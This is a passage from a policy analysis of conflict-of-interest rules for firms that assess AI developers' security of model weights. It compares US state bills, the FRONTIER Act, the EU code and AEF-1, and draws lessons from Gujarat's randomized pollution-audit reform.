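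The state can remove an assessor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Members of the public can report misconduct, and a firm may not punish employees who report violations. That protection could be useful, because employees may be the only people who know that their firm designed the system it is now assessing.

### Connecticut, New York and other states

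Connecticut has taken a smaller step with HB 5222. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law, passed in May 2026, lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot program. The IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A company that passes may use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, which gives it a reason to prefer a lenient IVO. The department's choice of IVOs will therefore matter, even though companies can choose whether to take part.

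New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but not to hire an outside assessor, so New York has little need for a rule on assessors' independence at present. DLA Piper (2026) found the New York, California and Illinois laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary license for IVOs that can show they are independent of the AI industry, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The state could withdraw the license if an IVO lost that independence. The proposal resembles the federal approach and would raise the same question of whether consulting for one developer should disqualify a firm from assessing another. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful.

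### Europe and the voluntary standards

Developers can sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for some models that are similar to others already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find anyone qualified. It also provides for outside security reviews.

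The code's test of independence is mainly whether the evaluator depends on the developer or is under its control. This should exclude a small firm that gets most of its income from one developer. The test is less useful against self-review, because a large consulting firm can design a developer's defenses and then assess them while getting only a small share of its revenue from that developer.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and it includes a commitment to an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord doesn't specify how independent evaluation should work, so a company might keep its promise by hiring a firm that also advises it. President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but that person would have no legal ban to enforce against auditors advising the companies they assess.

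The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that assess AI, has also written a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the developer's systems and its openness about the terms of the work. The standard is meant for evaluations of models, so it would need additions to work as a rule for firms that also sell network security. Developers and evaluators could give it some force by writing it into their contracts.

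### How the rules compare

| Law, bill or standard | Financial ties | Ban on services | Look-back period | Disclosure | Who enforces | Is weight security in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | Unclear | None reported | Summary and redacted report | State attorney general | Yes, through the framework |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Same as Illinois | Unclear | None | Redacted report, including staff conflicts | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Yes, through the framework |
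| FRONTIER Act: IVOs | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Funding sources and redacted reports | Under Secretary licenses IVOs; attorneys general can sue developers | Yes, through the framework |
| California SB 813 | Must not affect judgment; no pay tied to results | None specified | None specified | Annual report on funding changes | Government Operations Agency | Not specifically |
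| California AB 1405 | No tie likely to impair independence | No judging own work; accountants follow their own code | 12 months for the client's former staff | Public registry; report to the client | Government Operations Agency; accountancy board for accountants | If state law requires the controls |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Department of Consumer Protection approves IVOs | Depends on state standards |
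| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit | No outside audit | No outside audit | No outside audit | No outside audit | Framework only |
| EU code of practice | Evaluator should not depend on the developer | None specified | None specified | Developer reports to the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Yes |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No legal enforcement | Not specified |
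| AEF-1 | Minimum conditions on independence | No legal ban | No legal period | Conditions on openness | Voluntary | Not its main purpose |

Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a year before California assessors have to register, and an audit done only to satisfy Illinois law may never fall under California's rules. A security firm that redesigns a developer's defenses in 2027 could therefore argue that it may audit those defenses for Illinois in 2028, unless Illinois adopts the broader reading of "financial interest".

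## Which security services would an equivalent ban cover, and at what cost?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's list of forbidden services covers bookkeeping, pensions and share sales, so lawmakers could not copy it directly into a rule for security firms. The SEC's principles behind the list are easier to reuse. Under them, a firm that assesses an AI developer's security should not act as the developer's management or advocate, or judge its own work. That would rule out most of what the firm might want to sell the same developer. The firm could still attack the developer's defenses, report weaknesses and recommend improvements.

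### Eight security services

| Service | Would the assessor judge its own work? | Would it act as management? | Would it act as an advocate? | Likely rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Only if the developer counts regular tests among its defenses | No | No | Allow one-off tests |
| Architecture design | Yes | Usually, because design involves decisions | No | Forbid |
| Remediation | Yes, if it builds the fix | Usually, if it builds the fix | No | Allow recommendations, forbid building |
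| Round-the-clock monitoring | Yes | Yes | No | Forbid |
| Security products | Yes, while the developer uses them | Only if it also runs them | No | Forbid |
| Acting security chief | Yes | Yes | Often, when speaking to customers or regulators | Forbid |
| Incident response | Yes, if it stops the attack or had assessed the defenses | Yes, if it directs the response | Yes, if it helps the developer's lawyers | Allow some fact-finding |
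| Drafting the developer's security claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbid |

Penetration testing is hard to classify because it can be part of the assessment. The SEC lets an auditor do one-off checks of particular controls, but treats a company's regular internal audits as part of the company's own controls. The same distinction works in security. A firm that attacks a developer's network once and reports the results is assessing it. But if the firm attacks every month under a standing contract, and the developer counts those attacks among its defenses, an assessor would have to judge the attacks too. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for tests by an elite outside team, so an assessor that supplied the team would have to decide whether its own staff were good enough.

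Monitoring counts as a management task under the SEC's rules, and it also creates a serious self-review threat. Suppose a firm's analysts see a large transfer leave the developer's network and dismiss it as a backup. If the firm later assesses the developer, it may have to report that its own staff ignored a possible theft. The SEC had a similar concern that an auditor that found its own bookkeeping mistake might stay silent to keep the contract or avoid a lawsuit.

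A firm usually sells the same security product to many customers, so an assessor that reports a flaw in its own encryption software could lose much more in sales than the developer pays it. The conflict lasts as long as the developer uses the product, so any look-back period should begin when that use ends.

A developer looking for a permanent security chief might also ask a firm to supply an acting one. Independence rules bar auditors from doing this or recommending a candidate, because a firm that helps choose a manager has an interest in that manager's success.

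Incident response includes investigating an attack and stopping it. Under the SEC's rules, a company's audit committee may hire the auditor to investigate a suspected irregularity and report the facts, but the auditor may not help the client's lawyers defend the company. If a lawsuit begins during the investigation, the auditor may finish only if it keeps control of the work and the lawyers do not direct it. By analogy, a security assessor could trace how an intruder got in, but others should remove the intruder and rebuild the system.

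An assessor that approved a developer's defenses and later investigates a theft has a reason to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The comparison with accounting does not cover this danger, so the rules should also require a different firm to do the investigation.

Drafting a developer's security claims is the clearest case for a ban. An auditor may not prepare the financial statements it audits, and similarly, a firm that writes "our defenses meet SL3" for a developer should not assess that claim.

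Auditors may do some otherwise forbidden work if it falls outside the scope of the audit. A security rule could make little use of this exception, because attackers can move from one system to another. For example, if a developer's payroll staff log in through the same service as the engineers who handle the model weights, a firm that redesigned the payroll system would have to examine that service when it assessed the developer's security.

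### Recommending a fix and building it

The SEC considers designing and installing controls "fundamentally different" from testing them and recommending improvements, because design involves making decisions for the client. An auditor may even give recommendations to another company designing the client's system.

Suppose a developer's weights fill a one-terabyte file, and the assessor discovers that its network limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day for each account, not in total. A thief would need 100 days to copy the file with one stolen account, but only two days with 50.

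The assessor can report this and recommend a limit on the total. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a useful format for such findings, in which the assessor describes the problem and the evidence that would show the developer has fixed it. That evidence could be a test in which 50 accounts send data at once and the network stops them at 10 gigabytes altogether. The developer's engineers would decide how to enforce the limit. If the assessor instead sets the alarm, chooses who can override it and writes the software that counts the data, it will later have to judge its own choices.

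Kalkar and colleagues also want assessors to test each fix and check that it has not caused related problems. An assessor that does this is partly checking its own recommendation, but a test with a clear result, such as whether 50 accounts can remove the file in two days, leaves little room for bias. A recommendation to "divide the network so that a foreign intelligence agency cannot cross it" leaves far more room for bias, because no affordable test can settle whether the developer has succeeded. The SEC's distinction between recommending and building does not account for how easily a fix can be tested, so a rule for security might require a second assessor when testing is hard.

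Banning all recommendations would be a mistake. Even Brundage and colleagues, who favor strict separation, think an assessor's report should recommend ways to fix the problems it describes. Without recommendations, developers might take longer to fix vulnerabilities, giving attackers more time to exploit them.

### What the fees put at risk

In a hypothetical case, a security firm earns $40 million a year. One developer pays it $2 million for assessment and $6 million for remediation, and a bad finding would add 30 percentage points to the chance that the developer drops the firm altogether.

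| | With remediation | Without remediation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the developer | $8 million | $2 million |
| Firm's total revenue | $40 million | $34 million |
| Developer's share of the total | 20% | 5.9% |
| Expected loss from a bad finding | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |

The expected loss is 30% of what the developer pays the firm. Giving up remediation cuts it by three-quarters, to $600,000, which still gives the firm a reason to be lenient. These figures cover one year's revenue, so both losses would triple if the developer would otherwise have stayed for three years.

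A firm that hopes to sell remediation also has a reason to exaggerate weaknesses, at least until the developer hires it to fix them. It then has a reason to say that the repairs worked. Kalkar and colleagues argue that assessors should not earn more for discovering more failures, but an assessor that also sells remediation often will earn more that way.

A ban would force the firm in this example to choose, and it would give up the $2 million assessment to keep the $6 million remediation contract. If most skilled firms made the same choice, a ban would make assessors more independent but less capable. The loss of skill could be serious for the security of model weights, where a weak assessor may miss the attacks that matter most.

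### Limits on dependence

A milder rule would limit the share of revenue an assessor can earn from one developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The firm in the example is over both limits with the remediation contract and under both without it.

Such a limit would still allow some remediation. If the firm's other clients kept paying it $32 million, it could sell the developer about $1.6 million of remediation under a 10% limit, or about $3.6 million under a 15% limit. Either would let it rebuild the data limit for $200,000 and then assess its own work. The rule would hardly constrain a very large firm. The developer's $8 million would be only 0.08% of revenue at a firm that earned $10 billion a year.

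Specialists would find the limit much harder to meet. A firm that sold only assessments, and only to frontier developers, would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and 11 to stay under 10%. There may not be that many suitable developers. Brundage and colleagues recognize this and suggest that AI might need a higher threshold. They add that a firm could stay under a limit more easily if it also served other AI companies or did other kinds of work.

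A sector-wide ban on consulting could make it harder for a firm to stay within a limit on dependence, because the ban would remove some of the firm's other income. The firm could replace that income by working for banks or hospitals, which would not create the same conflict of interest.

### Four ways to separate the work

The table below compares four possible rules for this firm. It assumes that only six firms have the skills to assess the developer, that all six consult for at least one developer, and that this developer uses two of them as consultants.

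| Rule | Revenue at stake with this developer | Does the firm judge its own work? | Firms that could assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | $8 million | Yes | 6 |
| Separate teams | $8 million | Yes, but different people do the judging | 6 |
| Client-by-client ban with a look-back period | $2 million | Only if old work is still in use after the period ends | 4 |
| Sector-wide ban | $2 million | Rarely | 0, unless some firms give up consulting |

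Disclosure is cheap and doesn't reduce the number of assessors a developer can choose from. But an insurer that learns about the $6 million contract still won't know how much to discount the report, and in the coin-jar experiment people discounted biased advice too little. Disclosure would work better if the insurer could reject the report and ask for another assessor.

If separate teams do the consulting and the assessment, reviewers don't grade their own designs. To report a flaw, though, they would still have to embarrass colleagues and risk $8 million of the firm's revenue. Separation is especially hard in a small firm, where the same few people may be the only ones who understand attacks by foreign governments. The firm could help by giving the head of assessment no share of the consulting profits, much as British regulators have asked of the largest audit firms.

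A client-by-client ban removes most of the self-review threat, but a look-back period covers only past consulting. The firm could assess the developer in 2027 and take the $6 million remediation contract in 2028. It would have to stop assessing the developer but would still be $4 million a year better off. A lenient report in 2027 might help it win that contract. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by requiring the firm to wait at least a year after its last report before consulting for the developer.

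A sector-wide ban would also cover the firm's business with other developers. Suppose the firm earns a combined $12 million a year from remediation at two of them. If a harsh report on the first developer adds five percentage points to the chance of losing each of those contracts, the firm's expected loss rises by $600,000, as much as it stands to lose from the assessment contract itself.

The firm might also have sold one developer a design that it later finds when assessing another. If it criticizes the design, it also tells the first developer that its defenses have the same weakness. A client-by-client ban would not prevent this conflict, because the firm did not sell the design to the developer it is assessing.

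### Brundage and colleagues' case for strict separation

Brundage and colleagues want "strict boundaries" between assessment and other work such as consulting. They also recommend restricting non-audit services, publishing a register of conflicts, and requiring a waiting period for people who move between developers and assessors in either direction. They argue that independence creates credibility, and that an assessor's reputation depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. They note that similar requirements are standard in financial auditing and European aviation certification.

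They don't specify whether the boundary should apply to each client or to the whole sector. Financial auditing, one of their main models, uses a client-by-client ban. Their point that other work could reduce an assessor's dependence also suggests they would let it keep some other business. Kalkar and colleagues are more specific, reasoning from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that an IVO should not sell remediation or advice to the companies it evaluates.

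Brundage and colleagues would allow exceptions because so few people have the necessary skills, but want assessors to justify them and disclose them prominently. For example:

- If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, someone who recently worked for a developer could join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but could not lead the assessment.
- The lead assessor should hold no shares directly in the developer. Other members of the team could hold shares if they disclosed them.

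These examples concern an individual's past job or investments. None of them would let a firm repair a developer's defenses and then assess them.

Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead assessor could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest making the lead assessor sign the findings. Signing gives the lead assessor a reason to check the work, but it won't help much if they can't understand the subcontractor's specialist work.

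Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Strict separation would cost these organizations less than it would cost large consulting firms, which may compete with them for assessment work. This is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but the conflicts in the examples above are still real.

### Are there enough capable firms?

Developers and assessors want to hire the same scarce experts, those who know how a leading intelligence agency attacks. Nobody appears to have published a count of the firms that could imitate such an attack. The nearest figures come from Brundage and colleagues, who estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff focused on evaluating frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo about 15 to 20, while the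 UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff.

Many of these people test models and may not be able to judge a network's defenses. Conventional security assessors are much more common, but Brundage and colleagues call the assessment of AI-specific risks, including protections for model weights, "far less developed".

One assignment can occupy much of a small organization's staff. Mowshowitz described a four-month assignment at OpenAI that involved six people from Apollo. That would be 30% to 40% of Apollo's staff, based on the headcount that Brundage and colleagues gave, although Apollo may have grown since then.

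In the example with six capable firms, a client-by-client ban leaves the developer four possible assessors, but a long look-back period could leave far fewer. Suppose the developer always uses two consultants and replaces one each year. Under a three-year look-back period, its two current consultants and the three it most recently dropped would all be ineligible, leaving one firm. A two-year period would leave two.

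If only one firm were eligible, it could charge a high price, and the developer could not replace it if its work was poor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has cautioned that a handful of organizations should not control oversight of AI companies, AFP reported. A badly designed independence rule could concentrate oversight in that way.

Rules to protect trade secrets could worsen the shortage. Reuters reported one proposal to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. If developers applied this to whole firms, five developers would need five of the six firms as assessors, leaving one firm to advise all five developers.

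These examples treat the number of firms as fixed, but some firms might give up consulting if assessment paid better. To match what the firm earns from remediation, the developer in the example might have to pay $6 million a year for an assessment instead of $2 million. The largest developers could afford this. The $6 million a year would be less than 0.2% of AI spending for a company at the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold, but 1.8% for a developer that spends $1 billion over three years.

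Higher fees would not quickly produce more people with experience of state attacks, so lawmakers would also need to make good use of the existing experts. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both suggest that a lead assessor could hire specialists from other organizations while remaining responsible for the result. For example, an independent firm could borrow two hardware experts from a consulting firm that had never worked for the developer. Government specialists could also do some of the work, as they already do for the Pentagon's most demanding security assessments.

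AI can save assessors time, but it cannot yet reliably replace experts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that their AI agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

An assessor would have too few people to imitate a full state attack even without a ban. If the firm in the example earns $250,000 per employee per year, its $2 million fee pays for eight people for a year, while the attacker that RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand has about 100. The assessor would have to rely heavily on studying designs, interviewing staff and testing selected weak points. These methods leave a lot to its judgment, so the shortage of experts makes independence more important as well as more expensive.

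### Does another firm make a leak more likely?

Suppose each firm with access to a developer's defenses has a 2% chance of leaking something useful in a given year. If the developer uses two consultants and one of them also assesses its security, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. Hiring a third firm as the assessor raises that chance to about 6%.

The developer can reduce that extra risk and still use a separate assessor. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of the assessor's team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that designates IVOs check their physical security and cybersecurity. They would also limit what IVOs can copy or keep. An IVO that mishandled secrets could lose its designation and face legal penalties.

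Hiring a second firm to assess security can also protect the developer from a spy at the first. A foreign agency might recruit an engineer at the consulting firm to leave a backdoor in the system that holds the weights. If the same firm assesses the system, the engineer may be able to influence which parts it checks. If a different firm assesses it, the agency has to compromise that firm too or hope that it misses the backdoor. If each firm has an independent 2% chance of employing such a spy, the chance that both do is 0.04%. A skilled spy might still hide the backdoor well enough to fool an honest assessor.

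Secrecy is another reason to limit how many developers one firm serves. Brundage and colleagues note that sensitive information could pass between AI companies that share an assessor. A firm that assesses one developer while designing defenses for its competitor would have an obvious chance to use what it learned from one in its work for the other. The need for secrecy therefore gives some support to a sector-wide ban, but the shortage of experts counts against one.

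A developer could use secrecy as an excuse to keep an assessor away from its weakest systems. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons including "security risks". A person familiar with developers' past dealings told Reuters that what developers treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. The overlap would be especially large in weight security, because the assessor most needs a detailed map of the defenses, which is also what the developer most needs to hide. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access.

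### Do people who fix a system assess it better?

People who repair a system can learn things that a visiting assessor might miss. An engineer who built the data limit knows which shortcuts the team took and which alarms the staff ignore. An assessor who has never worked on the system may spend weeks finding this out. If four people each need an extra three months, that is one person-year, or $250,000 at the rate above, which would add an eighth to the cost of a $2 million assessment.

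Anthropic has made a related argument for choosing Accenture as an evaluator, saying that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI informs its approach to safety. That experience comes from work for many other companies, so a client-by-client ban would not remove it. Research on accounting firms also suggests that auditors can benefit from consultants' expertise without consulting for the companies they audit. A sector-wide ban would remove more expertise, because no firm could advise one developer on protecting its weights and then use what it learned to assess another.

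A new assessor can get much of the inside knowledge by interviewing the engineers who built the defenses, studying their design records and reading earlier test reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead assessor see the results of any security tests the developer buys separately. These sources would not tell the assessor everything, especially if the engineers were reluctant to discuss their mistakes.

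Familiarity can also hide weaknesses. When the SEC set its rules on replacing audit partners, it weighed the benefits of a "fresh look" against those of continuity. An engineer who designed a data limit without considering that a thief might use 50 accounts may well overlook that possibility again when testing the limit.

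## Would a ban be enough while developers choose and pay their assessors?

A ban on other services would stop an assessor from judging its own designs, but the assessor would still want the developer to hire it again. In the earlier example, the security firm's expected loss from a bad finding was still $600,000 after it gave up remediation work. A field experiment on pollution audits in India suggests that changing who chooses, pays and checks assessors can make their reports much more honest, although pollution is far easier to measure than security.

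### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Developers could find a favorable assessor even if every assessor were honest. Suppose a developer can choose among four firms, and each has a 20% chance of sincerely judging a weak defense to be good enough. If someone else picks the firm, the weak defense has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can learn all four firms' views before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass it is 59%, assuming the firms judge independently. Over time, the most lenient firms would also win the most work.

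Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

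AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says a key design flaw in current plans for independent verification organizations is that developers would typically select and pay them. Unpaid assessors can feel similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need developers' cooperation to examine future models, so they may avoid findings that could lose them access.

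### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private firms, which the state calls environmental auditors, to measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. Each audit team had to renew its certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

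These safeguards did not work well. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many pollution auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

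The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
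3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The colleges could not compete for these audits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in smoke, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit.

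The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the re-checks found only 14% there.

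About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the original paper found a significant reduction only in water pollution, and no significant increase in how often plants met the limits.

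More honest reports changed what only the dirtiest plants did, probably because the regulator was most likely to penalize those plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state, using software to assign auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. The regulator also adopted predetermined fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The expansion shows that a government can run such a system, but not that the improvement lasted. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

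### Which part of the reform worked

Nobody can say how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test them separately. There is some evidence that the bonuses helped, since reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when the bonuses began, with no similar jump at the other plants. But all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the increase.

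Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If the regulator only raises the fee, auditors can keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. If it only adds re-checks, auditors known for leniency still win business from plants that choose their own auditors. If it only assigns auditors, the fee may be too low to pay for real measurements. A law that copied the central fund but left out the re-checks therefore might not produce similar results.

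None of the four parts was a ban on other services, so the experiment did not measure how well such a ban works. The results suggest that an assessor can be very lenient even when no consulting fees are at stake.

### Re-checking security

The re-checks worked because the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. A second security assessor could repeat factual tests in much the same way, such as checking whether one administrator can still recover the encryption keys alone, or whether 50 accounts can together send out more data than the network should allow.

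An assessor could not measure whether a developer's defenses would survive a year-long attack by an intelligence agency. A successful test attack reveals a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the testers weren't skilled enough. Brundage and colleagues similarly point out that an AI model may be capable of worse behavior than testers find.

Two honest assessors may also disagree, as RAND's experts did about its highest security levels. A bonus for matching the second assessor could encourage the first to report whatever it expects most experts to believe. The defenses may change between the two visits, so both assessors could be right even if their conclusions differ.

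The small number of AI developers would also make random re-checks less informative. In Gujarat, a 20% chance of a re-check produced many comparisons for measuring each auditor's accuracy. If five developers each had one assessment a year, the same rate would produce one re-check a year on average, which would reveal little about any assessor's accuracy.

Planting known weaknesses might be a better option. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing assessors' skills during their routine work, without telling them which cases are tests. An oversight body could ask a developer to create an account that appears to give one administrator access to the encryption keys, but opens only a dummy file. If the assessor doesn't report the account, it has either missed the weakness or concealed it. These tests would cover only the kinds of weakness that the oversight body already understands, and the developer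 could warn a friendly assessor.

### Six ways to change the incentives

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What changes | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, through compulsory fees | An independent administrator | Pleasing the developer no longer wins assessments | The administrator may choose badly or have favorites |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | Leniency can cost the insurer money | Undiscovered thefts produce no claims |
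| Government assessors | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | The assessor needs no repeat business | Political pressure and limits on pay |
| Mandatory rotation | The developer | The developer | Each client is worth less to the assessor | More firms learn the developer's secrets |
| Assessor oversight body | Developers or the government | The developer | Leniency can cost a firm its license | The body needs the same scarce experts |
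| Review ordered by a regulator | The developer | The regulator or the developer | A second firm may expose a poor assessment | The regulator needs a reason to order it |

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make AI developers pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on the expected amount of work. A separately governed administrator would run the fund, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the choice of assessors. Assessors would compete by submitting plans for the work, and the committee would check that each had the necessary skills and security before comparing prices. A developer could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick its own.

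The fund would pay assessors for completing stages of the work, whatever they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original assessor could veto.

This plan gives officials more discretion than Gujarat's lottery does. Officials could assign a hardware security specialist to a developer with unusual hardware, but assessors would have a reason to please the officials. If the officials mainly wanted low prices and few disputes, assessors might learn to provide those. A random draw among qualified firms would reduce this problem, but it would match assessors to developers less well.

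A fund financed by a few large companies also needs protection from them. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. Compulsory fees would be safer. A fee of 0.1% of AI spending would raise about $3.3 million a year from a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, more than the $2 million cost of the assessment in the earlier example.

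Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, industry-wide levies, and business customers in high-stakes or regulated fields. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no model yet because there is so little evidence. Business customers seem a poor choice to pay for assessments of model weight security. A hospital that uses a model has good reason to care about its patients' data, but a stolen copy of the model would mostly endanger other people.

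A services ban would still be necessary with a pooled fund, because an assessor assigned by the administrator could still assess a developer leniently in the hope of selling it remediation.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved weak defenses might have to pay for the resulting losses, so it would have a reason to hire a strict assessor. The Institute for Law and AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner may spend too little on fire safety because much of the benefit goes to the neighbors, but an insurer that covers most of the neighborhood gains from protecting all of it.

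Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory insurance program in which developers would pay a fee, priced by risk, for each training run above a certain size, and recommended basing the fee on the effective computing power used. If the fee depended only on computing power, however, a developer would save no money by protecting its weights better. To reward better protection, the insurer would need to know how good the defenses were, and would still depend on an assessor to find out.

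Insurance is poorly suited to this risk because a victim may never discover the theft. Suppose an insurer would have to pay $500 million after a theft, and a stricter assessment costing an extra $2 million would reduce the chance of one from 2% to 1% a year. The stricter assessment would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year, well above its extra cost. But if only one theft in ten led to a claim, the saving would fall to $500,000, and the insurer would do better to buy the cheaper assessment.

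Developers could shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient assessor. Strict insurers would lose customers until a large claim proved them right. A disaster could also cost more than an insurer owns, and the insurer would have no financial reason to worry about losses beyond what it could pay.

Some insurers do not want to cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Stolen weights are a different risk, but theft by a foreign government would probably be even harder to price. If private insurers refused to cover it, a legal requirement to buy cover would stop developers from operating unless the government provided it.

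### Government assessors

A government assessor does not depend on developers for business and may know more than a private firm about how foreign intelligence agencies attack. The Pentagon already uses its own staff for its most demanding contractor assessments. But governments also buy AI models, and may want their own country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Officials could therefore be reluctant to publish a report that embarrassed an important supplier or delayed a military project.

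Governments would also have to compete with developers for staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million in annual funding as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart had substantially less. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a nongovernmental body might be better at licensing assessors because governments face salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts. The same problems would affect a government team that did the assessments itself.

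Competition rewards assessors for giving customers what they want, and a developer that chooses its own assessor may want an easy pass. This weakens the claim that competition keeps assessors' standards current, which is part of a broader argument for private assessors that AI Frontiers summarizes. The other part is that private assessors are closer to the technology.

### Mandatory rotation

A firm that can assess a developer for only three years has less future income to protect. If the contract paid $2 million a year, annoying the developer would put $4 million in later fees at risk in the first year and none in the last. The firm might still go easy on the developer to attract other clients or to win consulting work after its term ends.

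Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop pollution auditors from filing false reports, so rotation is not enough when companies choose the replacement. It may still help, since nobody tested what would have happened without the limit. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the act did not include it.

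Rotating assessors would put a developer's model weights at greater risk, because each new firm is another group of outsiders who must learn how the weights are defended. If four firms were eligible and each served a three-year term, all four would have studied the same developer's defenses within ten years.

### Oversight of the assessors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, which inspects and disciplines financial auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an assessor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that such a body examine some assessments at random, along with those that have the most serious consequences and those that attract credible complaints. An assessor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo its analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious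 or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its license.

Inspecting assessors' work could help even when nobody knows how secure a developer is. Inspectors can check whether the assessor ran the tests it claims to have run, followed up on warning signs and had evidence for its conclusions. They can't easily detect an assessor who did all this but decided every uncertain point in the developer's favor.

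Gujarat's regulator could already revoke auditors' certification, yet false reports were common. The power to punish is therefore not enough if nobody examines the work closely. An oversight body for AI would need inspectors who understand attacks by foreign governments, and it would have to hire them from the same small group of people that developers and assessors hire from. Its files would also describe the security weaknesses of several developers, making it a very attractive target for spies.

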